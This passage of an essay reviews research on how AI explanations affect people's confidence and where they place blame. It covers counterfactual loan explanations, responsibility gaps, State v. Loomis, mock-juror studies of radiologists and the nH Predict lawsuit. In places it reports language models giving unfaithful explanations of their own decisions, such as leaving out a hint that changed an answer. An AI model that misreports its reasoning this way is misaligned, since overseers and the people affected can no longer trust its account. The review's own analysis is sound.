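In a second experiment, finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. Explanations cut their overconfidence from 11.8 points to 4.2, mainly among participants who thought the AI's reasoning differed from their own. The researchers think the disagreement made people doubt themselves. On harder loans, which people judged correctly about 46% of the time, explanations brought average confidence closer to accuracy, lowering it from 67.5% to 61.0%. But they also lowered confidence from 69.8% to 66.2% on loans that people judged correctly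 about 80% of the time, where it was already too low.

These explanations described the AI's general behaviour. The paper contrasts them with the explanations of individual predictions in a 2023 study by Bauer and colleagues. In that study, people changed their understanding of the task only when an explanation confirmed what they already believed. An explanation may therefore reduce overconfidence or reinforce it, depending partly on whether it challenges the reader's beliefs.

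A weak explanation can also make people reconsider their own answer. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), 4,302 online workers decided whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Some saw an AI's answer, and some also saw the words it was based on, such as "normal" and "clear". The researchers took the majority answer of three people for each sentence.

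Explanations helped most with sentences that unaided readers had got wrong. They raised the share of correct answers from 76.4% to 88.9% when the AI was right, and from 25% to 50% when the AI was wrong too. In the latter cases, the AI often cited words such as "canal" and "left", which have no obvious connection with an abnormal finding. Genc and colleagues think that seeing such poor grounds made readers question their own first impression as well as the AI's answer.

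The study did not observe anyone changing their mind, because a separate group gave the unaided answers. Only 184 of the 1,048 majority answers made with AI help were for sentences that the unaided group had got wrong. According to the paper's abstract, explanations help most when the AI's confidence is high, but the detailed results show a significant benefit only when it is low.

### Knowing the reason without being able to change the result

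People can feel that an explanation gives them something to act on when it doesn't. *Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) defines such pitfalls as harmful effects of explanations that nobody intended, unlike dark patterns, which designers use to deceive people. Its main example is an earlier experiment in which participants imagined that they were stranded space explorers and watched videos of robots fetching food across a field of boulders and lava. All the robots made the same moves. One gave reasons in words, another only announced its moves, and a third displayed numerical estimates of how good each possible move was, without saying what the numbers meant.

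Participants with a background in AI found the robot with the numbers the hardest to understand, but rated it more intelligent. Many also thought they should be able to act on the numbers later. The numbers ranked the possible moves without giving reasons, so they would not have helped anyone find the cause of a failure. Participants without this background also took the mysterious numbers as a sign of intelligence, but didn't expect to use them. Some knowledge of AI therefore seems to have created a false expectation of control. This evidence is indirect because it comes from comments about robots that participants could only watch.

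A counterfactual explanation seems to offer more control, at least to a refused loan applicant. In an invented example, a lender gives applicants one point for each $1,000 of annual income and five for each year of credit history, then subtracts two for each $1,000 of debt. It approves anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant with an income of $40,000, two years of credit history and $5,000 of debt scores 40, so the lender refuses her.

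| Case | Income | Credit history | Debt | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | $40,000 | 2 years | $5,000 | 40 | Refused |
| Higher income | $60,000 | 2 years | $5,000 | 60 | Approved |
| Longer credit history | $40,000 | 6 years | $5,000 | 60 | Approved |
| Several smaller changes | $45,000 | 3 years | None | 60 | Approved |
| The same changes after an update | $45,000 | 3 years | None | 54 | Refused |

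Suppose a lender rejects an applicant who earns $40,000 and has two years of credit history. The lender could tell her that she would have been approved with an income of $60,000, or with six years of credit history. She understands both explanations, but she can't raise her income by half, and waiting four years won't help if she needs the money now. Both describe the model accurately, but neither gives her practical control over the decision.

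The combination of smaller changes is more useful. Suppose the lender tells her about it, and she spends a year paying off her debt and finds a slightly better job. Meanwhile, the lender updates its model with new data, and it now gives only three points for each year of credit history. She has done everything the explanation listed, but she scores 54 and the lender refuses her again. The explanation was true of the old model, and the lender never promised to keep using that model. She would have had real control only if the lender had agreed to honour the old conditions long enough for her to meet them.

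When a language model both makes a decision and explains it, the change it says would alter the decision may not do so, even with the current model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models' answers changed when the input was changed as their own explanations proposed. Larger models did better, and each doubling in size was associated with a 12-point rise in the success rate. A lender can run the same test by putting the altered application through the model before sending the letter, but the test doesn't show whether the applicant can make the change or whether it will still be enough next year.

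The loan officer may have no more control than the applicant. She can explain the score correctly and may even think it unfair, but she can't change the decision if her employer doesn't let her approve anyone with fewer than 60 points. She still gives the applicant the bad news, so she is easy to blame for it.

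## How explanations change whom people blame

An explanation could affect both whether the loan officer deserves blame for a refusal and whether people blame her. It might give her the knowledge she needs to answer for the decision, which would make blaming her fair. It might also lead people to blame her, the applicant or the AI for something the developer did.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) summarise his argument in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*. Responsibility requires both knowledge and control. When a machine learns and adapts by itself, its manufacturer can't fully predict what it will do and its operator can't fully control it, so there may be nobody to hold responsible if it causes harm.

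*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of April, a Black woman who applies for a management job. A fully automated hiring system ranks her last because of her race and gender, so she is no longer considered. She could blame a human manager who rejected her on those grounds, but in this case no person excluded her.

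Baum and colleagues give two reasons to care about this. First, a manager who knows that others can blame him has an incentive to decide carefully. Second, it seems unjust to leave April with nobody to blame, like the victim of a natural disaster, when people built and chose the system that harmed her.

Baum and colleagues accept that April should sometimes blame the people who built or bought the system, but they think this often fails. So many people may have contributed that nobody can work out who was at fault, and companies can take advantage of the confusion. Even a well-tested system can go wrong when an applicant has an unusual combination of characteristics, and developers often lack the data they would need to test for bias, such as applicants' sexual orientation. The system might even be the least biased one that anyone could build and still treat a few people unfairly, in which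 case its developers have done nothing wrong.

They conclude that a person should usually make the final decision, with the AI only giving advice. They allow exceptions when there is no time for a person to decide, such as when a self-driving car is about to crash.

### How reasons could let a person answer for a decision

Putting a person in charge does not close the gap if she doesn't understand what she is deciding. Baum and colleagues rely on what philosophers call the epistemic condition, under which people are responsible for an action only if they were in a position to know what they were doing. The same action can have several descriptions, and someone may know only some of them. If a woman turns on a light and, because of a freak wiring fault, electrocutes her neighbour, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution.

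Suppose Herbert, a personnel manager, decides on April's application with advice from an officially accredited system. The system recommends rejection because it is biased, but Herbert has good reason to think it is fair, so he follows the advice. He knows he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her, so on this view he is not responsible for the discrimination.

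An explanation could change that. If it cites April's race, Herbert knows that following the advice would be racial discrimination. If it cites her university, her hobbies and her postcode, he might realise that the university is a historically Black college and that her neighbourhood is mostly Black. He could then check how the system rates similar candidates from elsewhere. If he rejects her without checking, April can fairly blame him.

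Baum and colleagues think explanations matter most when the person and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three because of her experience, her grades and her foreign language. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell whether following the advice would wrong April or ignoring it would harm the company. An explanation would let him weigh the system's reasons against his own and defend his decision.

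They argue that unexplained advice creates a dilemma. If Herbert agrees with the system, the advice was pointless. If he disagrees and his own reasons are not conclusive, his choice is arbitrary, so he can't properly answer for it.

Both halves of the dilemma are a little weaker than they look. Agreement can be useful, because two judges who tend to make different mistakes are more likely to be right when they agree. When their judgements conflict, Herbert has a basis for choosing between them if he knows how often each judge has been right before. Baum and colleagues concede this second point, but reply that track records are hard to establish in hiring, where nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have done. That seems right for hiring, but it is less convincing for tasks like diagnosing melanoma, where a biopsy can settle who was correct.

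Their argument also depends on the explanation being faithful, which they define as citing information that actually contributed to the recommendation. Young's tests suggest that this is hard to achieve, since language models often failed to mention a hint that had changed their answer. If the system writes that April lacks management experience when her postcode was the deciding factor, Herbert is no closer to knowing that he is discriminating, but it will look as if he could have known.

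### The scapegoat argument

Lima and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations of important decisions that an AI makes or largely determines could widen the responsibility gap. They think these explanations could make scapegoats of both the AI and the decision subject, meaning that each could take blame that belongs wholly or partly to another party. The 2022 paper supports its claims with other people's research rather than a new experiment.

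| Claim | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Blame is a response to the reasons behind an action | Philosophical, with some psychological evidence | People ignore reasons when they blame |
| An AI that gives reasons looks more blameworthy | Empirical | People blame an AI no more when it explains itself |
| A decision subject who gets an explanation looks as if she had control | Empirical | An explanation does not make people think she had control or blame her more |
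| Her control is not real | Factual, and varies from case to case | She can use the explanation to change the result |
| Blaming the AI or the decision subject protects the developer | Empirical | People who blame them blame the developer just as much |
| Developers can exploit this, and some will | Partly technical, partly a prediction about motives | Developers have no such choice, or never use it |

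According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, we blame people when the reasons they acted on show an attitude that violates what we expect of them. Psychologists have found that good reasons reduce blame and bad ones increase it. People also expect reasons when they ask why an AI rejected them, so Lima and colleagues infer that an AI that gives reasons may seem an appropriate target for blame.

Lima and colleagues suggest two ways in which explanations could lead people to blame an AI. People treat beliefs and desires as signs that an action was intentional, so an AI that appears to have reasons may seem to have acted on purpose. People also blame those who could have prevented a harm, even if they didn't intend it, and an AI that explains itself may seem more capable. For the second route, Lima and colleagues cite research showing that people rely too heavily on AI advice, partly because they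 trust its explanations too much. This evidence is indirect, because people can rely on a tool, such as a thermometer, without thinking it deserves blame when it is wrong.

The argument about the decision subject starts from a theory of when humans have meaningful control over a machine. One requirement is that someone understands what the system can do and what its effects will be. Explanations are meant to give the decision subject this understanding, and supporters of counterfactual explanations say these help people contest a decision or get a different one next time. Onlookers may conclude that an applicant who was told how to qualify for a loan has only herself to blame for a second refusal. But she may not have had meaningful control, as the case of the lender that updated its model showed.

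Rubel and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally suspect action. For example, a landlord who doesn't want families with children might buy a screening system, set it to penalise large households and tell each family that "the system found a high risk of damage to the property." This differs from a responsibility gap because the landlord knew what would happen and controlled it, but the system makes the decision look as though it was out of his hands. The explanation may help him, because a family that has received a reason might not ask who chose the settings.

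Lima and colleagues point out that blame could shift even if nobody intends it. A developer who adds explanations in good faith could still benefit if people start to see the AI as the decision-maker.

### Choosing among explanations that disagree

A company doesn't have to lie to present a decision in a favourable light, because there are usually many accurate explanations to choose from. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, demonstrate this with one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. They ran several algorithms that produce counterfactual explanations. These are five of the results:

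| Algorithm | Details changed to get approval |
|---|---|
| SEDC | Bank account |
| DiCE | Other investments |
| CBR | Time at current address, bank account |
| NICE (the version that makes few changes) | Time at current address, job status, time in job, savings |
| WIT | All 14 details, including sex |

Only WIT changed the applicant's sex. A lender worried about a discrimination claim could pick any of the other explanations and still be telling the truth. The results don't show that the model discriminated, since WIT changed everything at once and the applicant's sex may have made no difference. For the same reason, she couldn't tell from the DiCE explanation whether her sex had counted against her.

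The explanations differ because there is no single correct way to summarize why a complex model gave an output. Feature attributions also differ, because each method makes its own assumptions about how to divide credit among the inputs. Goethals and colleagues describe three ways a provider can exploit this without changing the model or its data. The provider can switch to another type of explanation or change the settings of the current one. If the method involves chance, the provider can also rerun it until it produces a convenient explanation.

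This freedom does no harm when both sides want the same thing, as when a company's engineers look for faults in their own model, but it becomes a problem when a bank has to explain a refusal to a customer who suspects discrimination. Goethals and colleagues list avoiding blame among the possible motives, along with "fairwashing", or making an unfair model look fair.

Their work shows that providers could do this, but not that any have. They describe it as a risk to study before such methods are widely used. They also cite research showing that most developers choose between conflicting explanations by arbitrary rules such as personal preference. If so, many convenient explanations may reach customers without anyone planning it. The bank may also choose the explanation instead of the developer, so the scapegoat argument applies to organisations that use an AI as well as those that build one.

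### Whom observers blame

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) later tested part of the argument in three experiments with 1,153 Americans. Participants read a short story about an AI that made a decision about someone called Taylor, then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and the organisation using it deserved.

In the first experiment, 209 people read about a technology firm's AI that rejected Taylor for a job. Some read no explanation, some read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and some read that the AI had rejected her because she was a woman. In the second, 406 people read about a hospital's AI that classed Taylor as a non-urgent patient although she had symptoms of a heart attack. After waiting eight hours, she either saw a doctor and got medication or died. The third experiment, with 538 people, added stories about kidney failure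 and about a Black patient. In those stories, the AI cited race, which doctors can lawfully take into account in some decisions about kidney disease.

Participants agreed that the AI had explained itself more when it gave a reason. But across the three experiments, an explanation by itself made no detectable difference to how much they blamed the AI, the developer or the user. With about 385 people for each type of explanation, the margin of error would be roughly 0.14 standard deviations, so the experiments could have missed a smaller effect, but probably not a large one.

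The content of the explanation did matter. People blamed developers more when the AI gave a discriminatory reason, and they also blamed users more, but to a lesser extent. Differences between the explanations accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer in the hiring experiment, and 6% to 7% in the hospital experiments. Blame for the AI hardly changed. People apparently took the discriminatory reason as evidence against the people who built and used the system, as supporters of explainable AI would hope.

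This is the opposite of what we would expect from the scapegoat argument. If people blamed an AI for its reasons as they blame a person, an AI that said it had rejected someone for being a woman should have received much more blame. Participants also gave the AI less responsibility for making sure decisions were correct. In the hiring experiment, they rated its obligation at 2.7 out of 6, compared with 4.1 for the developer and 4.0 for the firm, and explanations didn't change these ratings.

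The experiments offer weaker evidence on whether blaming the AI protects the developer. Lima and colleagues sorted participants' written comments and found that people who blamed the AI gave the developer about a third of a point more blame than others did. This suggests that people don't divide a fixed amount of blame. However, some people may blame everyone more, which would hide any tendency to shift blame from one party to another.

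Another analysis in the same paper suggests the opposite. People who didn't mention the developer or user when commenting on the AI blamed the AI more. They also blamed the hospital slightly less in both hospital experiments, and the developer slightly less in one of them. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to change how people see the AI. Lima and colleagues tried this in the third experiment by telling some participants that the AI had learned without explicit rules from its developer, but this barely changed how independent people thought the AI was.

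The experiments left two parts of the original argument untested. Nobody asked participants how much they blamed Taylor, so the experiments can't show whether explanations shift blame to the decision subject. The explanations gave Taylor nothing to act on, whereas the argument about false control mainly concerns counterfactual explanations. The stories also had no individual user, such as a doctor or loan officer, who saw the explanation and accepted the advice.

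### Whom users blame when they followed the advice

Someone who has followed an AI's bad advice has a reason to feel guilty and might want to blame the AI, unlike someone who only rates a story. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) looked for this tendency in two experiments on mushroom picking, reported in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*.

In the first study, 410 people looked at photographs of 15 mushrooms and decided which to pick, with advice from an AI app. Half also saw a heat map and similar images from the app's training data. Afterwards, the participants imagined that they had trusted the app about a mushroom and given it to a friend, who was then poisoned. They rated how much they and the AI were each to blame, from 1 to 7.

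People who saw explanations blamed the AI less (3.72 against 4.15). They blamed themselves slightly more (5.53 against 5.34), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Leichtmann and colleagues suggest that explanations make an AI harder to use as a scapegoat, because a user who saw how it reached its answer had a better opportunity to notice a problem.

The second experiment, with 501 people and ten mushrooms, tested three kinds of explanation separately and didn't confirm the result. Average blame for the AI was again lower with explanations (4.53 to 4.62) than without them (4.72), but none of the differences was significant. The confidence intervals allow for a modest reduction but rule out an increase of more than about 0.18 standard deviations with any of the explanations, so the experiment is still useful evidence against the idea that explanations draw blame to the AI.

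It also gave little sign that people blamed the AI to spare themselves. There was almost no correlation (0.01) between how much they blamed the AI and how much they blamed themselves. People who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (0.63), which fits the comments in the experiments about Taylor. Participants blamed themselves and the AI about equally, the developers less and the friend least. The friend was the victim but still received an average blame rating of 3.70, on a scale where 1 meant no blame at all. The friend had never seen an explanation, and the researchers don't report whether explanations changed this rating.

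Participants blamed themselves more if they thought they could have recognised the mistake, although the correlation was weak (0.17). If explanations make users feel that they should have noticed an error, some will blame themselves even when the explanation gave them no real chance of noticing it. These experiments don't establish that this happens, because participants only imagined the poisoning, and the story didn't include an explanation of the AI's wrong answer, so they had to guess whether they would have spotted the mistake.

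### Whether users feel less responsible while deciding

Users could also shift responsibility to the AI before anything has gone wrong. If they feel the outcome is up to the AI, they may check its advice less carefully. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), tested this with 200 people who judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw a feature attribution for the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct.

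After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers fitted a statistical model of how these ratings related to behaviour. They conclude that explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which led people to trust it more and attribute more responsibility to it, and that both changes made people more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. However, once the model accounted for trust and responsibility, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer such switches.

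The experiment provides much weaker evidence for this chain than the conclusion suggests. Only the explanations were randomly assigned, and they made the AI seem only slightly more transparent (0.19 on what appears to be a standardised scale). The later steps are correlations between ratings, and someone who likes AI may rate it as transparent, competent and responsible for that reason alone. Comparing people who saw explanations with those who didn't avoids this problem. Seeing explanations had a correlation of about 0.10 with both holding the AI responsible and making wrong switches. With 200 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant, so neither effect is clear.

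Participants rated the AI's responsibility after finishing the task, so relying on the AI may also have led them to rate it as more responsible, rather than the reverse. Someone who had changed several answers to match the AI's would be right to say that the outcome was largely due to its estimates, which was close to the wording of one of the questions. Another was whether the AI should get credit for what was accomplished. These questions measure contribution and credit, but someone might agree that an AI had contributed most of the work and still accept the blame if the result was wrong.

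Matschak and colleagues are right that feeling less responsible could explain some overreliance. This idea fits earlier research they cite, which found that people think more carefully when they expect to justify their decisions. To test it properly, researchers would need to vary responsibility itself, for instance by telling some participants they will have to defend their answers, and see whether explanations do less harm in that group.

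### How much of the scapegoat argument the data support

The argument's weakest claim is that an AI attracts more blame by explaining itself. Observers blamed the AI about the same with or without an explanation, and mushroom pickers blamed it the same or slightly less when it gave one. However, the explanations in these experiments were short reasons or marked images. None of the experiments included a language model that discusses its reasons at length and apologises for its mistakes, which might seem much more like someone who can be at fault.

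The claim that a company can protect itself by choosing what to explain has better support. Lima and colleagues found that developers and users received more blame when an explanation revealed discrimination, but no more than usual when it gave an innocent reason. Goethals and colleagues found that a provider can often give an accurate explanation that leaves out a sensitive characteristic. Together, these results suggest that a company with a discriminatory model could avoid the extra blame without saying anything false or shifting blame to the AI, because people would not realise there was anything to blame anyone for. This is an inference from two separate pieces of work. Nobody has yet shown observers a discriminatory decision with a carefully chosen explanation and then revealed what it left out.

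The claim about decision subjects is still open. A fairly simple experiment could test it. Researchers would describe a loan applicant whom a lender refuses twice, tell only some observers that she received advice on how to qualify after the first refusal, and ask all of them how much she is to blame. The same experiment could include a loan officer who saw the explanation and followed the AI's recommendation. Lima and colleagues suggested in 2022 that responsibility may shift from developers to users because users are closest to the harm, but left the question for later research.

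## Explanations and the legal responsibility of the person who decides

An organisation that lets an employee make the final decision on an AI's advice also decides how she must justify that decision. It may require her to write down her reasons when she overrides the advice, but not when she accepts it. If the AI explained its advice, the file on an accepted recommendation already contains the AI's reason. If the decision turns out badly, the organisation can point out that she made it, had the authority to refuse the advice, and had the explanation on her screen. But people often miss errors in an AI's advice even when it comes with an explanation, and the file doesn't show this.

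These rules affect what a cautious employee does. Suppose she expects an amount of blame b₁ if she accepts advice that proves wrong, and b₂ if she overrides advice that proves right. If she thinks the advice has a probability q of being right, overriding it is the safer choice for her only when

q · b₂ < (1 − q) · b₁, which is the same as q < b₁ / (b₁ + b₂)

If a decision-maker wants to minimize blame, and wrongly following the AI's advice brings as much blame as wrongly overriding it, she will override whenever she thinks the advice is probably wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, this is also best for accuracy. If a mistaken override brings three times as much blame, she will override only when she thinks the advice is more than 75% likely to be wrong, so she will follow advice that she thinks is 70% likely to be wrong.

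An explanation could move the threshold either way. If a plausible reason on file halves the blame for accepting bad advice, the threshold falls further, to about 14%. If people instead think the explanation should have alerted her to the error, and triple the blame, the threshold goes back up to 50%. Writers on law and technology have predicted both effects.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator can protect an automated system by absorbing the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

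One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the accident but had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish argues that this view persisted even after experts had described the faults in design and management.

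Much like an unfaithful explanation, the displays gave the operators a coherent but false picture of what was happening, and then made the mistake look like the operators' own.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. She objects to treating those actions in isolation from the decisions of designers, managers and regulators. That makes the concept hard to apply precisely, because people can disagree about how much control an operator had. The concept also covers blame in newspapers, not only in court judgments, and someone the press blames may never face a legal claim.

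### Rules that require human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found that people can't do the oversight the policies require. He also found that, by assuming people can, the policies make faulty tools look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm those tools cause. Green does not think explanations solve the problem, because they don't reliably help people judge an algorithm's advice and can make people defer to it more.

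Some policies sensibly require officials to justify an override in writing, since an official can override an algorithm out of prejudice as well as good judgement. But if accepting the advice requires no justification, a busy official has a reason to accept it.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would also have to provide evidence that its planned human oversight works, and then submit the justification and the evidence to public review.

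His first claim is too strong if it means that people can never oversee an AI. Many participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze study caught the error when the highlighted path went through a wall. This doesn't weaken the proposal, because an agency whose staff can catch errors should be able to show that with a test.

### *State v. Loomis*

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had to decide how far a defendant is protected when a judge makes the final decision. Prosecutors had charged Loomis over a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that Rudin criticises. COMPAS rated his risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending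 in general and of reoffending violently, each from one to ten, and all three scores were high. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

The judge and Loomis saw the same copy of the assessment. It showed the three bars and a list of 21 questions and answers about Loomis's criminal history, including his 12 earlier arrests. Neither could see how COMPAS weighted the answers or turned them into scores, because its developer, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the court didn't even know whether COMPAS was comparing him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

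Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The court disagreed, because he could check the 21 answers and argue from other evidence that the scores were wrong. That helps a defendant whose file contains a mistake, but it does little when the answers are all correct and the score is too high because the tool gives some of them too much weight.

The court did limit the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may the scores be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must also carry a written warning that covers these limits and five further points:

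- Northpointe has not disclosed how COMPAS weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

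The judgment also requires Wisconsin judges to explain what other factors independently support the sentence, even when they agree with the score. This requirement is easy to meet because, as the court notes, COMPAS scores are based largely on criminal history, and a judge can cite the same history as an independent reason. The trial judge said that he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. The state Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given them little or no weight. But two assessments of the same criminal record will often agree even if both are wrong, so the scores corroborated less than they seemed to. It is also impossible to check whether he would have imposed the same sentence without them.

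Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's own lack of understanding was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. Sentencing judges therefore have to allow for weaknesses in a tool that the lawyers could not adequately explain to the state's highest court. Green criticises this kind of reliance on human judgement.

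The court decided only whether the sentence could stand. Northpointe was not a party, and the court did not address a developer's liability for a bad score.

### The "interpreter's trap"

A 2026 paper in *AI & Society* uses COMPAS to argue that explaining the scores might have made the judge's position worse. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”*, a summary of that paper, describes a judge with two bad options. She can follow a score that may reflect biased data, or use her own discretion, which counts for less than a score that looks scientific. If she follows a high score and turns out to be wrong, she can defend herself by citing the evidence she had, but if she departs from it, she has to justify this personally and takes the blame for whatever happens next.

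According to the paper, an explanation makes agreeing with the score even easier to defend. A line such as "prior arrests" gives the judge a convenient reason to put on record, but it describes what affected the score rather than a legal reason for the sentence that a higher court could review. The author calls this "accountability washing" and expects explanations written by language models to make it worse, because they are persuasive and may not reflect how the system reached its output. The author proposes using readable models and giving people an effective right to contest their results.

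In the invented example of blame, the interpreter's trap is the case where an explanation lowers b₁. In Elish's crumple zone, b₁ is high because the operator takes the blame for going along with the machine. Both can be true of the same job, since colleagues and superiors may excuse someone who followed the usual tool, while reporters and lawyers who later look into one disaster ask why she didn't notice.

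The paper is presented as a case study meant to generate concepts, so it doesn't measure how often judges suffer for departing from a score. Some evidence suggests that judges feel free to do so. Kentucky required judges to consider pretrial risk scores from 2011, and Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that this led to only a small increase in releases. Judges gradually returned to their old habits. But many of those scores came with a recommendation to release, and a judge who detains someone anyway rarely gets blamed, since nobody can show that the defendant would have behaved well. The trap is more plausible for high scores, which are the paper's main concern. Wisconsin's corrections department also expects its staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, so at least some institutions tell people to override the tools.

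### How mock jurors judge doctors

Researchers have measured part of this asymmetry in medicine by asking members of the public to act as jurors. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues described a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Participants were more likely to consider the radiologist legally culpable if an AI had detected the abnormality, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* They were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had missed it too, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In terms of the invented example, b₂ was larger than b₁, even though the patient suffers the same missed diagnosis in both cases.

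The researchers also told some participants how often the AI made mistakes, which made them judge a radiologist who had disagreed with it less harshly. Jurors have good reason to want this information. Suppose ten of 1,000 scans show a bleed in the brain, and an AI flags nine of these and 45 of the 990 healthy ones. Only nine of its 54 flags, or one in six, are correct. A radiologist who looks carefully at a flagged scan and dismisses the warning will usually be right. But patients sue when the warning was right, so a juror who sees only one such case may think that ignoring the AI was reckless.

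Bernstein told Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, that the findings have implications for patients and lawyers as well as radiologists. A hospital that wants to avoid lawsuits could conclude that its radiologists should agree with the AI whenever they are in doubt. This policy would protect the hospital in cases that reach court, but in the example above it would also send 45 healthy people for further tests.

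A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's workflow also affects perceived liability. The 282 participants read about a hypothetical malpractice case and sided with the patient significantly more often when the radiologist had read the scan once than when the radiologist had read it twice. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein said that having radiologists read each scan twice takes longer but lowers their perceived liability for a missed finding. According to a separate AJMC report, nobody knows whether a second reading also protects a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality too, and the experiment can't predict the outcomes of real trials.

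In *When Does Physician Use of Artificial Intelligence Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI's treatment recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors reduced their risk of liability by accepting the advice. When it recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard care offered no similar protection. Jurors therefore seem to consider both what doctors normally do and what the AI advised.

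These experiments varied what the AI advised, what the jurors knew about its errors and how the doctor worked, but not whether the AI explained its advice. Jurors might be harsher on a radiologist who read a clear explanation of a correct finding and rejected it. If she accepted a wrong finding that came with a convincing explanation, they might be more lenient, or they might decide she should have noticed the error.

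### Liability sinks and the nH Predict lawsuit

Elish mentions the term "liability sponge" for an operator who absorbs responsibility. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues make a similar argument about British doctors in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024). If a doctor makes the final decision with an AI's advice, an injured patient would naturally claim against the doctor or her hospital, and may then find it hard to recover anything from the developer. They are predicting how existing law would apply rather than describing a series of past cases. The doctor may not have to pay personally, since hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence, but she could still face a disciplinary investigation.

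Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe a wider division of liability, in which developers can face product liability claims, organisations that use an AI can face negligence claims, and users come under contributory negligence. Contributory negligence normally means carelessness by the injured person, so the term fits someone who harms herself by misusing an AI better than it fits a doctor, who would face an ordinary negligence claim from her patient.

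Their main example is a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that the American insurer UnitedHealth used in managing patients' care after they left hospital. In 2023, families of patients who had died sued the company, alleging that the algorithm systematically denied care that physicians had approved. They also alleged that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that nH Predict served only as a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

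The alleged error rate comes from the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It may not apply to all denials, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If 100 of 10,000 patients who were denied appeal and 90 of them win, the number of wrong denials among the other 9,900 is still unknown.

UnitedHealth's reply shows that responsibility for an error can depend on who made the final decision. If reviewers really decided each case, the algorithm made no denials, and an error appears to be the reviewer's. But the news organisation STAT reported in November 2023 that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length that the algorithm predicted. A reviewer with a target like that is formally allowed to disagree with the algorithm but has very little freedom to do so in practice.

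In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the families' claims but let the claims for breach of contract and of good faith go ahead. UnitedHealth had told patients in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The company's defence and the families' case therefore both depend on whether people actually made them. Killoran and Park described the case as ongoing in April 2026. The families have sued the company and not its reviewers, so for now the dispute over who pays is between the patients and the insurer.

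### What European law requires

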